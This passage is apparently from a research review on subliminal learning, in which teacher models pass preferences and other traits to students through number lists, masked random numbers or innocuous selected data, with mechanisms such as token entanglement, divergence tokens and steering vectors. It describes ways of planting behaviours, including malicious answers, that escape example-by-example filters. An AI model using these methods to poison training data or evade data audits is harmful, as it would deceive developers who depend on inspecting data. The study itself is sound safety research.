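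*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* provides another sign that the student is reconstructing the teacher's weight change. In its version of the MNIST experiment, the students train with LoRA at various ranks. With enough noise images, the students' accuracy rises with rank until about 16, then levels off. Up to that point, it closely matches the accuracy the teacher would have if its weight change were reduced to the same rank.

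However, findings from MNIST may not apply to language models. Blank and colleagues froze the MNIST student's weight matrices and trained only its biases, the constants that each layer adds to its activations. The student's accuracy stayed near 10%. They believe that something close to adding constants to activations happens in the language-model experiments, so the two effects may work differently even though they look alike.

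### Which parts of the network have to match?

The MNIST network is small enough that researchers can change the student's starting weights one layer at a time. Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning Through Noise* and concluded that the teacher and student need compatible output layers but don't need the same hidden layers.

They divide the output layer into two parts, which they call heads. The class head turns the activations of the last hidden layer into digit predictions, and the auxiliary head turns the same activations into the extra outputs. Before training the student, they gave one part of it new random weights and left the rest as the teacher had started. Their results, averaged over 20 runs, were as follows:

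| Part of the student with new random weights | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Accuracy approaches the teacher's as the number of extra outputs grows |
| One or both hidden layers | Transfer is weaker but returns with enough extra outputs |
| Auxiliary head | Transfer is severely reduced |
| Class head | Accuracy stays at chance |

The heads matter because they convert the network's hidden activations into outputs. If the teacher and student have the same auxiliary head, the student has to produce similar activations in its last hidden layer to reproduce the teacher's extra outputs on thousands of noise images. It can learn to do this from a random start. If it also has the teacher's class head, that head will convert those activations into digit predictions as it does in the teacher. A student with a different class head might learn the same activations, but its head would not map them to the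 right digits, and nothing in its training would correct this.

Transfer occurred even when the student's architecture differed from the teacher's. Students with one hidden layer more or fewer than the teacher still learned to recognise digits, as did a convolutional network, a type designed for images, with roughly the same number of weights. But the student had to be about as expressive as the teacher. If its first layer was too narrow, it couldn't reproduce the teacher's outputs, and if the layer was too wide, it fitted the particular noise images without learning anything general.

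Transfer also depends on how much information passes through the extra outputs. Students with only one extra output reached about 83% accuracy when given many noise images, but their accuracy then began to decline. When each pass used only 1,000 noise images, adding extra outputs couldn't raise accuracy above about 29%. Tasks with more than ten classes were also harder to transfer, although the teacher still performed well on them.

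Transfer can also fail when the student and teacher start with identical weights. When Brockers and colleagues made the hidden layers very wide, the students' accuracy collapsed, mainly because noisy gradients pushed the student's auxiliary head away from the teacher's during training. So in this setting, identical starting weights are neither necessary for transfer nor enough to ensure it. This is consistent with the theorem, which shows only that a shared start makes the first step harmless or helpful.

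The implications for language models are less clear, since they produce numbers and animal names through the same output layer. Brockers and colleagues suggest that the part of this layer that scores number tokens could act as the auxiliary head, and the part that scores animal names could act as the class head. If so, two models might need only similar output layers for a trait to pass between them, and different models from the same family might be similar enough. The researchers present this as a prediction that still needs testing.

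*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) offers a competing account, in which much more has to match. It argues that a teacher writing number lists behaves almost like a random network, in which a love of owls shifts the numbers arbitrarily. A student can pick up the preference from those numbers only if it has the same arbitrary connections. Two models that learned from similar text might have similar ideas about owls but connect them to different numbers, so in practice the teacher and student would have to start out nearly the same. This also explains why shuffling the numbers in each reply destroys the signal, which would be odd if individual numbers carried the preference by themselves.

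### Tests with different language models

Blank and colleagues ran the standard number experiment with teachers and students from different model families, and with Qwen models of different sizes. They collected 5,000 answers from each student.

| Teacher | Student | Animal | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Cat | 2.0% | 67.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Cat | 2.7% | 2.9% |
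| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Cat | 17.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Cat | 8.2% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Cat | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Cat | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| OLMo-3-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Dog | 10.1% | 5.2% |
| OLMo-3-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Tiger | 8.4% | 2.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | OLMo-3-7B | Cat | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | OLMo-3-7B | Dog | 11.9% | 13.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | OLMo-3-7B | Tiger | 11.3% | 6.2% |

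The preference rose by almost 66 points when the teacher and student were the same model. It rose by no more than 1.3 points in any other pairing, and in several it fell. These comparisons are with the student before training, not with a student of a neutral teacher, so they can't rule out a small effect in those other pairings. Training on numbers may have lowered Qwen's preference for dogs by more than 5 points for unrelated reasons, which could hide a gain of a point or two, but not one close to 66 points.

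The results for the other Qwen sizes are the most informative because these models come from the same developer and family. Brockers and colleagues thought that similar output layers might be enough to pass on traits between models this closely related. With about 10,000 number lists, similar output layers evidently weren't enough. But the models' hidden layers have different widths, so their output layers can't be identical as they were in the MNIST experiments. The results therefore count against the prediction but don't quite refute it.

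Models can differ somewhat and still pass on a preference. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* tested 13 snapshots of a model from the later part of its pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Each snapshot served as a teacher for every other. Transfer was weak when both snapshots came early in this range and generally improved when either the teacher or the student came later.

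This pattern is hard to explain by similar weights alone. An early teacher and an early student copied from the same snapshot have identical weights, which is the best case under the theorem, yet a late teacher passed its preference to an early student more successfully than an early teacher did. Transfer seems to depend on something built during pretraining, as well as on whatever the models share from the start.

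Traits can sometimes pass between unrelated models too. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* reports an experiment with one million number lists from a cat-loving Qwen2.5-7B, about a hundred times the usual amount. A student based on Llama-3.1-8B never named the cat in 1,000 answers before training, but named it in a few percent of its answers afterwards. A Qwen student trained on the same lists named it in 57% to 80%. The Llama result comes from one run for each setting, but runs with 200,000 of the lists showed the same gap between the two models.

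A shared base model greatly strengthens transfer through numbers, but it may not be strictly necessary. A developer who trains on a modest amount of number-like data from another company's model probably faces little risk of picking up its traits this way, though that conclusion doesn't extend to ordinary text.

### Selecting data instead of writing it

The clearest claims of transfer between model families come from logit-linear selection, a method in which the teacher writes none of the training data. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) take an existing dataset that developers use to make models more helpful. They keep only the examples that best fit a chosen behaviour, even though none of the examples displays it.

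Each example in such a preference dataset has a prompt p, a preferred response r⁺ and a rejected response r⁻. A student trains to make the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. To choose examples, the researchers write a system prompt s that describes the behaviour, such as answering in Spanish, and have a model M score each example:

Δ = [log P(r⁺ | p, s) − log P(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log P(r⁺ | p) − log P(r⁻ | p)].

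P is the probability that M assigns to a response. The first bracket measures how strongly M favours the preferred response with the system prompt, and the second measures this without it. The score is therefore how much the system prompt strengthens the preference.

Suppose the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses are −40 and −38 without the system prompt, and −42 and −43 with it. The score is (−42 + 43) − (−40 + 38) = 1 + 2 = 3. As expected, the Spanish prompt makes both English responses less likely, but it lowers the log-probability of the rejected one more. The researchers keep the highest-scoring examples and train a student on them without the system prompt.

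In Aden-Ali and colleagues' main example, the original dataset contains no Spanish, yet the student answers in Spanish after training on the selected part. They report that the same method can produce a preference for an animal and the persona of an evil ruler. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Syla and Li's (2026) notes on a lecture by one of the researchers, adds that the experiments exclude examples directly related to the behaviour.

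The theory behind the method is that a language model's log-probabilities have a fairly simple structure. Aden-Ali and colleagues assume that there are two functions, φ and ψ, that turn text into vectors such that

log P(r | p, s) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(p, r).

The system prompt then contributes a direction, v = φ(s) − φ(∅), where ∅ is an empty prompt. An example supports the behaviour if its vector points slightly along v. Most examples that have nothing to do with Spanish will still point slightly along v or away from it by chance. One such example has almost no effect, but thousands that all point slightly the same way can have a large effect together.

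Shetty (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them*, says that vectors with about 10,000 entries capture most of the structure in the models researchers have examined, and that this structure is absent in a network with random weights and develops during pretraining. This may be related to the finding that transfer strengthens as pretraining continues, though neither result establishes a connection.

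This theory also covers the owl experiment because, unlike the theorem about shared weights, it doesn't require the teacher's weights to change. The owl prompt makes certain number lists more likely, so the teacher's lists tend to point along the owl direction, and a student trained on enough of them moves in that direction.

It also makes a different prediction about other models. Syla and Li set out the further assumption that ψ is roughly the same in all language models. If so, an example that leans towards Spanish for one model should do so for another, and the model that selects the data need not be the model trained on it. Aden-Ali and colleagues report that the effects do transfer across model families.

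However, the same assumption implies that number lists from an OLMo teacher should influence a Qwen student, and Blank and colleagues found that they didn't. The two results are consistent if models represent ordinary sentences in similar ways but associate different things with arbitrary digits. That would be unsurprising, since all of these models learned from similar text, which constrains the meaning of a sentence much more than the associations of a number like 847. But ψ would then be universal only for some kinds of data, which is a weaker assumption than the one in the lecture notes.

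*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* provides independent evidence that the selection method works when the same model selects the examples and is trained on them. A small model, OLMo-2-1B, selected examples meant to give it a love of owls, and it acquired the preference with several public datasets. The transfer depended on the training settings, and with one dataset it nearly disappeared when the researchers weakened the penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour. The study didn't test whether one model can select examples for another, so the evidence for transfer between model families rests mainly on Aden-Ali and colleagues' own experiments.

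Logit-linear selection also falls outside the strict definition of subliminal learning, because people or other models wrote the responses before anyone chose the behaviour. This makes it more worrying in one respect, because a dataset could have an unexpected effect even if every response came from a trustworthy source. The effect comes from which examples someone kept.

### Did traces of meaning remain?

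Researchers have reported that traits can pass between different models through filtered answers to ordinary questions. If the answers really contained no trace of the trait, this would be strong evidence that subliminal learning doesn't need a shared base model.

Two 2026 replies, one by Arthur Conmy and one by Helena Casademunt and colleagues, argue that traces of meaning remained in the data. According to the summary of this work in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, language models and people can often identify the teacher's preference by reading the answers. A different model could then learn the preference from the same faint hints. This kind of transfer is closer to ordinary learning from subtle evidence than to the transfer in the owl experiment.

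*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* gives some support to this reply. The researchers had another model repeat the filtering, and it rejected about half of the sampled answers that contained suggestive words but only 2% of the others. At the lowest LoRA rank, students trained on the answers that passed showed the preference about half as often as before. This result, from a single run, suggests that leftover meaning carried a good part of the effect. It can't show whether the remaining half came from hints that the second filter also missed or from something that has no meaning to a reader.

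A similar doubt applies to logit-linear selection. Syla and Li correctly say that the selected examples needn't mention the behaviour, but a system prompt about loving owls might favour responses that are warmer or more interested in nature. Removing examples about owls wouldn't remove these qualities. If different models respond to the selected data because they all learn from such qualities, the method is still a serious problem for anyone who checks examples one at a time, but it is weaker evidence that meaningless signals can pass between models.

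Even number lists may carry some meaning. In the experiment with one million lists, the researchers filtered replies only by format, so a cat-loving teacher might have written numbers associated with cats slightly more often, and Llama could have learned the same associations from ordinary text. Training the Llama student on a million lists that pass the stricter filter Blank and colleagues used would help to test this. If the student still came to prefer cats, leftover meaning would be a much less likely explanation.

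## How can meaningless data carry a meaningful trait?

A number such as 087 has no particular connection with owls in human writing, so the connection that lets numbers pass on a preference for owls must lie mostly in the network that teacher and student share. Researchers first looked for it in the output layer, which scores every possible next token, and later in the activations that feed that layer.

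### Token entanglement

To choose its next token, a language model gives each token in its vocabulary a score, or logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Each token has a fixed vector u in the output layer, and its logit is the dot product of u with h, the activations that reach that layer:

logit(owl) = u_owl · h.

The vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens, but h has only thousands of entries. The tokens' vectors therefore can't all lie at right angles to each other, and a change in h that raises the logit of "owl" will also shift the logits of unrelated tokens. Zur and colleagues call two tokens entangled if raising the probability of either one also raises the probability of the other. They suggest that a preference for owls reaches the student in three steps:

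1. The owl prompt makes "owl" more likely at every position, even where the teacher is writing numbers.
2. Some number tokens are entangled with "owl", so the teacher writes them slightly more often.
3. The student learns to give these numbers a higher probability, and the probability of "owl" rises with them.

To find entangled numbers, researchers told Qwen2.5-7B to love owls, asked for its favourite animal, and looked among the answers less likely than "owl" for the most probable number, which was 087. They then reversed the experiment, again without any training. When they told the model in the system prompt to love the number 087, "owl", which had started with a probability of about 1%, became one of the five most likely answers. When they used 23 instead, the model's preference for cats rose from 1% to 90%.

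Zur and colleagues found that prompting with a number worked for 12 of 18 animals, while training on number lists worked for seven. Both methods worked for bears, cats and penguins, and both failed for bulls, dogs and lions, which suggests that they have something in common. For most animals, the entangled numbers appeared more often in lists from the teacher that loved that animal than in lists from other teachers, as the second step predicts. Counting these numbers often revealed which animal a dataset's teacher loved. This is consistent with classifiers failing on single lists, because the excess is visible only across many lists, and only to someone who knows from the model which numbers to count.

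The prompting experiment is weaker evidence for the third step than it seems. A model given "087" in its prompt processes the number through every layer before it answers, but the hypothesis is about overlap between two tokens in the output layer. That overlap may also be small. A space with thousands of dimensions can hold tens of thousands of vectors that are almost at right angles to one another, so the size of the vocabulary alone doesn't show that "owl" and "087" interfere noticeably.

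*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) tests the output layer more directly. The researchers trained one student and changed only the output vector of the trait's token, replacing it with vectors whose overlap with neighbouring tokens they had set by hand. None of the trait came through when there was no overlap, and the trait's logit generally rose further as overlap increased, with a rank correlation of 0.73 across 27 vectors. Entanglement can therefore carry a trait, but the main set-up used masked noise, and the effect was about ten times smaller with ordinary number lists. The researchers don't claim that entanglement is the main route for preferences.

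Zur and colleagues' attempt to block the transfer also left much of it intact. Entangled numbers usually have low probabilities, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 nano write number lists using only tokens with a probability above 5%. Students of the owl-loving teacher then acquired the preference about 28% of the time instead of 60%. Zur and colleagues conclude that rare tokens contribute to the effect but don't fully explain it.

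The students' answers after training are also evidence against the hypothesis. If training had only made the word "cat" more likely, a student should sometimes give "cat" as its least favourite animal too, but Blank and colleagues report that this never happens.

### Divergence tokens

Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues tested entanglement in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* by removing the entangled tokens from the student's training. The student still acquired the trait, according to Blank and colleagues. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* reports that Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues also found the teacher doesn't need to sample its tokens at random. The second finding is a serious problem for the entanglement account, which relies on unlikely numbers appearing in the data. A teacher that always writes its most probable token (greedy sampling) would never write a number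 it considers unlikely.

Greedy sampling also makes it easy to see where teachers differ. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, explain that with this method, teachers with different favourite animals write nearly identical datasets. Suppose the cat teacher continues a list with 312, 758, 204. Given the same request, the dog teacher might write 312, 758, 206. The token where they differ is called a divergence token. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, explain that at most positions the preceding text largely determines what comes next, but at a few positions several continuations are almost equally likely, so a slight bias can decide between them.

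Schrodi and colleagues then masked the divergence tokens, and the transfer largely disappeared. A masked token stays in the text, where the student can still read it, but it is left out of the loss, so the student isn't trained to predict it.

Weckbecker and colleagues tested the idea independently in three small models (Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-3B and OLMo-3-7B). They fine-tuned teachers to prefer different animals and marked the tokens where the teachers' predictions differed. These divergence tokens made up about 10% of the number data. They compared students trained only on divergence tokens with students trained only on the others. Across models and animals, classifying tokens this way separated effective from ineffective ones better overall than three methods that estimate each token's influence from gradients.

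However, divergence tokens aren't the only tokens that matter. For a preference for dogs in Qwen, the tenth of the tokens picked out by the best gradient method was enough to produce the full effect, but it included only 20% of the divergence tokens. The overlap was much greater at the top of the ranking, where divergence tokens made up 60% of the most influential 1% of tokens. In OLMo, the gradient method seemed to find a different signal altogether.

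Divergence tokens are rarer in text that leaves the writer less freedom. *Imprinting* (2026) compares two teachers based on Qwen3-32B, one that accepts harm and one that avoids it. Only about 2% of the tokens in their worked solutions to problems were divergence tokens, since two teachers that reach the same answer have few places where their word choices can differ. The most common individual divergence tokens were function words, punctuation and formatting symbols, and none of the 40 most common for either teacher was related to harm or safety. Counted together, though, content words made up most of the harm-accepting teacher's divergence tokens. The word "how" was a divergence token in 35% of its appearances, but "the" in only 0.4%.

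With greedy sampling, the signal lies in these tokens almost by definition, because a number that every teacher would have written at the same position can't reveal which teacher wrote it. It is more surprising that so few tokens are enough. But as Blank and colleagues point out, the finding locates the signal without explaining how training turns it into a preference. Even a complete list of these tokens wouldn't explain why a student that learns to write 204 instead of 206 comes to prefer cats.

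### A direction that teacher and student share

Blank and colleagues propose that the trait passes as a single direction in the model's activations. A researcher can push a model's answers towards a trait by adding a fixed vector, called a steering vector, to its residual stream. In their account, the cat prompt has nearly the same effect as adding such a vector to the teacher, and training on the teacher's numbers leads the student to add a similar vector to its own activations. They call this process steering-vector distillation.

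They compute one vector for each model. Let x be a request for numbers and h the activations in the residual stream. Then

v_teacher = average over x of [h_base(trait prompt, x) − h_base(neutral prompt, x)],

v_student = average over x of [h_student(neutral prompt, x) − h_base(neutral prompt, x)].

The first vector is the average change that the trait prompt makes to the base model. The second is the average change that fine-tuning makes, measured with the same neutral prompt before and after. Neither calculation uses questions about animals.

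Over the first 1,000 training steps, the student's change in activations became steadily more aligned with v_teacher. When a student was trained on numbers from a neutral teacher instead, the cosine similarity between its change and v_teacher stayed at about 0.1. All the vectors come from number requests, which would make them somewhat similar regardless of trait, so Blank and colleagues also subtracted the part shared across traits. The vectors of a teacher and its own student still pointed in similar directions, while vectors for different traits were typically nearly unrelated.

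Two similar vectors could still be by-products of training, so Blank and colleagues also added and removed each one. Adding a vector tests whether it is enough to produce the effect, and removing it tests whether the effect needs it. They tested v_teacher while the model wrote the training data and v_student while it answered questions about its preferences. In the main experiments, the teacher had a system prompt. They repeated the tests with a teacher fine-tuned instead on 400 questions and answers expressing a love of cats.

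| Test | Teacher with a prompt | Fine-tuned teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Add v_teacher to the base model as it writes numbers | Students acquire the trait well above the base rate | Students acquire about 50% of the usual preference |
| Remove v_teacher from the teacher as it writes numbers | Nearly all of the effect disappears | No transfer |
| Add v_student to the base model as it answers | The trait appears, but for cats in Qwen less strongly than in the student | 58% of the student's preference appears |
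| Remove v_student from the student as it answers | More than 50% of the effect disappears | More than 80% of the preference disappears |

The clearest result is that removing v_teacher stopped the teacher's numbers from passing on the preference, even though the teacher still had its instruction to love cats. The results for the student are less complete, because in Qwen neither adding nor removing v_student accounts for the whole preference. Blank and colleagues therefore don't claim that steering-vector distillation is a full explanation. They found the same pattern when the teacher wrote code or paraphrased ordinary text, and with several LoRA settings.

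They also chose the layers and the strength of the vector separately for different tests. For Qwen's main sufficiency test, they took v_teacher from layer 23 and tripled it, while for the removal test they took it from layer 20 and removed it from every layer. Such choices are common in steering-vector work, but they make it harder to say how much of the effect any one fixed vector explains. A separate measurement gives some idea. The cat prompt makes the teacher's own number lists easier for the base model to predict, and adding v_teacher at a single position in the input, without the prompt, produced 32% of that improvement.

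The steering account also predicts which preferences will transfer. If adding the prompt's average effect on activations doesn't make a model prefer an animal, a student that copies that effect perfectly won't prefer the animal either. Blank and colleagues computed v_teacher for 16 animals and measured how often the base model named each animal when they added its vector. Across the animals, this rate correlated at 0.752 with how often the trained student named the animal. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, the four animals for which the preference failed to transfer, never made the model name their animal. The peacock vector did work, and the peacock student, which needed ten passes through the data, ended up naming peacocks about as often as the steered model did.

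This result is useful because neither entanglement nor divergence tokens had predicted a student's preferences this well from a measurement made before training. But both rates come from the same kind of question, so an animal that Qwen seldom names for some other reason would score low on both. Blank and colleagues checked for this sort of problem in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. A strong vector can make a model name an animal in reply to anything, so they counted only strengths at which the model named the animal in fewer than 10% of answers to negative questions, such as which animal it likes least. With this limit, steering still helped to predict transfer.

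### How one vector can have two effects

Under the steering account, a vector that means "prefer owls" also affects numbers, and its effect is very different in another model. A small invented example shows how both can happen.

Suppose h has just two entries, and the vector for loving owls is v = (1, 0). In the output layer, "owl" has the vector (3, 0), the number 087 has (0.1, 2), and the number 412 has (−0.1, 2). Adding v to h raises the logit of "owl" by 3 and that of 087 by 0.1, and lowers that of 412 by 0.1. If the two numbers were equally likely before, the teacher now chooses 087 over 412 about 55% of the time.

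A student trained on many such choices has to learn the same 55% rate. The easiest way is to change h in the direction that favours 087 over 412, which is (0.1, 2) − (−0.1, 2) = (0.2, 0). To reach 55%, h has to move by (1, 0), which is exactly v. If the same change to h is present when someone asks about animals, the logit of "owl" rises by 3, and its odds relative to an animal whose logit stays the same grow about twentyfold.

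Suppose a different model is trained on the same data, and in this model "owl" still has the vector (3, 0) but the vectors of 087 and 412 are swapped. It has to move by (−1, 0) to write 087 more often, which weakens its preference for owls. The effect of v on owls is the same in both models because both have learned what owls are. Its effect on numbers varies by chance between networks, and a filter that removes every reference to owls leaves only this chance effect in the data.

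The example puts everything in the output layer, which makes it close to token entanglement. In a real model, the researchers add v at earlier layers, and later layers transform it according to the text so far. So the same vector can favour 087 after one number and 412 after another. This would also explain why shuffling the numbers destroys most of the signal.

Blank and colleagues tested whether a model's steering vectors helped it predict another model's number lists. Each model's vectors reliably helped it predict its own lists, but OLMo's vectors made Qwen's lists harder for OLMo to predict. With two versions of OLMo-3-7B, one for following instructions and one for extended reasoning, each version's vectors did help it predict the other's lists, as one would expect if the two still share many accidental connections.

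If the connections are accidental, making a network more random might strengthen the transfer. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* tests this by adding random noise to a model's weights and using the same altered copy as both teacher and student. The change in preference became 1.9 times as large in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as large in Llama-3.1-8B. If the signal depended on learned associations, such as the one between nine lives and cats, the noise should have weakened it. The experiment shows that arbitrary connections can carry a preference, but it can't show that they carry all of it in an ordinary model without added noise.

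*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports transfer between models without instruction training, even when they differ in their starting weights, pretraining text or architecture. It finds that the distribution of unrelated numbers can carry the preference. Arbitrary connections should not survive all of these differences, so some of the transfer may come from associations between numbers and animals that the models all learned from text. Steering-vector distillation, at least as Blank and colleagues describe it, doesn't explain this kind of transfer.

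However, their account also covers meaningless vectors. Blank and colleagues steered teachers with random vectors and trained students on the resulting numbers. The students' activations also moved towards the random vectors, but their answers didn't change recognisably. Vectors for pirate speech or Shakespearean language also passed to the students, and their answers changed as expected. When vectors for baby talk and slang had little effect even on the teacher, the students acquired the vector but not the manner of speaking. So the student seems to copy whatever vector the teacher was steered with, but only some vectors produce a trait.

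### How small differences add up

If each list contains only a slight preference for the trait, the student's training has to accumulate it. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, follow this process. For a request p and a reply r, they define a preference gap:

G(p, r) = log P(r | trait prompt, p) − average of log P(r | neutral prompt, p),

where the average runs over several neutral prompts. The gap is positive when the trait prompt makes the reply more likely. Single replies can have a gap of either sign, but the average over the teacher's own replies can't be negative. It equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, between the teacher's distribution with the trait prompt and its distributions with neutral ones. The average is above zero whenever the trait prompt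 changes the replies at all.

Training on one reply moves the student slightly along or against the trait's direction. Liu and colleagues define this direction by the probabilities that a model gives to a fixed set of texts, not by its activations. Part of each step follows the gap, and the rest depends on other features of the reply and on the training algorithm. The student drifts towards the trait if the first part adds up faster than the second.

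The gap was a poor predictor of the student's actual movement in a single step, with a correlation between 0.05 and 0.27 depending on the model and the trait. Liu and colleagues then sorted replies into ten groups by their gap and trained a separate student on each group for 200 steps. The correlation between a group's average gap and its student's total movement was between 0.77 and 0.85. Part of this increase is expected, because averaging over a group removes much of the variation between replies. The comparison still shows why it is hard to find the lists responsible for the trait by checking them one by one. Nearly all of a list's effect on the student is unrelated to the trait, and only the remainder has a consistent direction across lists.

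The movement also affected behaviour. When Liu and colleagues divided replies into six groups of 10,000, Qwen students trained on the groups with larger gaps showed a much stronger preference for owls. Among Llama students, only those trained on the top group showed a markedly stronger preference. Penalising movement along the trait's direction during training substantially reduced the transfer of both animal preferences and malicious answers. This intervention is better evidence that the direction matters than the correlations are.

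The drift account describes how a preference accumulates, but it assumes that a student moving along this direction on number lists will also answer differently about animals. Blank and colleagues come closest to showing this, because they compute v_student from number requests alone and find that adding it changes answers to questions about preferences. Their explanation of how training installs the vector is still preliminary. They find that the gradient on a teacher's data has a small, consistent component along v_teacher, but they disagree with other researchers about which training algorithms can use it.

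### Steering the teacher directly

Morgulis and Hewitt give the teacher a steering vector instead of a system prompt. They keep the model's weights fixed and train only the vector, so that the model answers preference questions with a chosen word or sentence. They then add the vector to nearly every layer while the model writes number lists, at the greatest strength that still lets it do the task. The student trains on 10,000 lists in the usual way. They call this method subliminal steering. Because they know exactly which vector the teacher was given, they can look for it in the student.

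In a comparison of steered and prompted teachers across four models and nine animals, prompted teachers passed on their preferences meaningfully only in Qwen2.5-7B, while steered teachers did so much more strongly in all four models. Steering the teacher also raised the student's probability of producing whole sentences, such as "Barack Obama is the CEO of Apple", which prompted teachers failed to pass on. These probabilities remained low, so a student would rarely have said such a sentence unprompted.

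The student's activations shifted in the direction of the teacher's steering vector, most strongly around the layers where the vector had been added to the teacher. When Morgulis and Hewitt steered the teacher at later layers, the student's largest shift also moved to later layers. When they subtracted the vector instead of adding it, the student generally changed in the opposite direction.

They also tried to recover the vector from the number lists. They froze the base model again and, without using the original vector, trained a single new one to make the steered teacher's lists more likely. The recovered vector was very similar to the original. When they added it at increasing strengths while the model answered neutral questions such as "What is this?", the model began to repeat the hidden sentence, and another language model could usually describe the bias from the answers. The lists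 of three-digit numbers thus contained a fairly precise record of a sentence about Apple's chief executive.

Morgulis and Hewitt conclude that the numbers encode the trait well but that it is hard to make the student act on it. For instance, the student's earlier safety training may keep it from writing a harmful sentence that its activations now favour.

In their preliminary experiments, however, recovery failed for lists from prompted teachers. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* argues from a similar failure that prompted and steered teachers pass on different things. In its experiments with Gemma 2B and Llama-3.1-8B, students of steered teachers added a vector much like the teacher's at the same layer. Students of prompted teachers showed no such peak in similarity at any layer, although they acquired the preference at least as strongly. The average change in a steered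 teacher's student favoured words such as "Cats" and "Eagles", while the average changes in prompted teachers' students favoured tokens such as "loneliness" and "Question", which are hard to connect with the trait.

Blank and colleagues, by contrast, found v_teacher and v_student closely aligned for prompted teachers, but the two studies compared different vectors. Blank and colleagues measured how the cat prompt changes activations on number requests, whereas the other study measured what happens when a model reads "Tell me about cats". Its prompted teachers never had that second vector, so there was no particular reason to expect it in their students. The studies also used different models and averaged activations over different parts of the text.

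The failure to train a single vector on prompted lists is harder to explain away, because it doesn't depend on which vector the researchers choose for comparison. It suggests that a system prompt changes activations differently at each position and that a fixed vector captures only the average change. This would also be consistent with some of the preference surviving when Blank and colleagues remove v_student. Their account is therefore strongest for teachers built with a steering vector. In the standard owl experiment, it explains much of the effect in Qwen and perhaps less in other models. It also fits preferences and manners of speaking better than skills, which a single vector does not always reproduce.

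### Random numbers without a teacher

All of these accounts start with a biased teacher, whose preference leaves a trace in its numbers. In the November 2026 experiment mentioned earlier, Long and Paulo used no teacher and changed the student's preference only by masking some of its random numbers.

To choose which numbers to mask, they first trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B on all the lists. They then calculated one gradient for predicting a given number in a list and another for naming the elephant as a favourite animal, minus the average for 16 other animals. The dot product of these gradients estimates whether training on the number would push the model towards or away from elephants. In the mathematical argument about shared weights, the same kind of product determines the effect of a small training step.

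Finally, they trained a new student from the original model with the most anti-elephant 27% of the numbers masked. This student named the elephant in 80% of its answers, compared with 17% for the untrained model. Masking the same share for other animals raised answers of "cat" from 2% to 54%, "lion" from 13% to 47% and "wolf" from 4% to 45%. It barely affected answers of "polar bear", and animals that the model seldom names, such as the snake, rose only to 6–8%. Masking the most pro-elephant numbers instead reduced answers of "elephant" almost to zero.

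When the student trained on all the numbers, the pushes towards and away from elephants roughly cancelled out, so its preferences barely changed. Masking removed the numbers that pushed one way. A biased teacher may have a similar effect by writing some numbers more often than others, in which case its preference matters only because it changes which numbers end up in the data. This is compatible with the steering account, since the numbers left after masking could push the student along an elephant direction even though no teacher had one.

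The effect came from many numbers. Long and Paulo ranked all the numbers by their estimated influence, divided the ranking into tenths and masked one tenth at a time. The rate of "elephant" answers rose steadily, from 1% with the most pro-elephant tenth masked to 50% with the most anti-elephant tenth masked. It makes sense that the influence was spread more widely here than with divergence tokens, because a random list has a free choice at every position, while a greedy teacher has one at only a few.

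The influential numbers differed between models, even those trained with the same recipe but a different random seed or data order. This is further evidence that the connection between a number and an animal is largely an accident of the particular network. Long and Paulo say they are unsure why the method works. One puzzle is that the ranking has to come from a model already trained on the random lists. When they ranked the numbers with the original Llama model instead, masking the anti-elephant numbers raised the rate only to 25–28%. A number's effect on the preference therefore seems to change during training, which no existing account predicts in detail.

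## When does the effect appear, and when does it fail?

Nief and colleagues called subliminal learning an artifact of LoRA in June 2026, after comparing Qwen2.5-7B students at ten ranks, from 1 to 512. They measured how often each student named its teacher's animal. Five of the ranks show the pattern:

| Teacher's animal | Untrained model | Rank 1 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
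| Cat | 9.5% | 15.4% | 39.0% | 12.3% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| Eagle | 4.7% | 10.3% | 22.8% | 21.1% | 71.9% | 6.5% |
| Wolf | 8.9% | 1.2% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 10.3% |
| Owl | 1.3% | 0.6% | 10.9% | 16.1% | 13.5% | 0.9% |

Each preference transferred best at an intermediate LoRA rank and more weakly towards the lowest and highest ranks. With full fine-tuning, the preferences didn't transfer at all, and Blank and colleagues found the same in Qwen, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. If the effect needed LoRA at a suitable rank, developers who train all of a model's weights would have little reason to worry about it.

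### One learning rate for every rank

Nief and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0002 at every rank. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights, and the best value depends on the rank. At rank r, LoRA's correction BA is the sum of r terms, each the product of one column of B and one row of A. A training step changes 256 terms at rank 256 but only one at rank 1, so a learning rate that suits a high rank can leave a rank-1 student almost unchanged.

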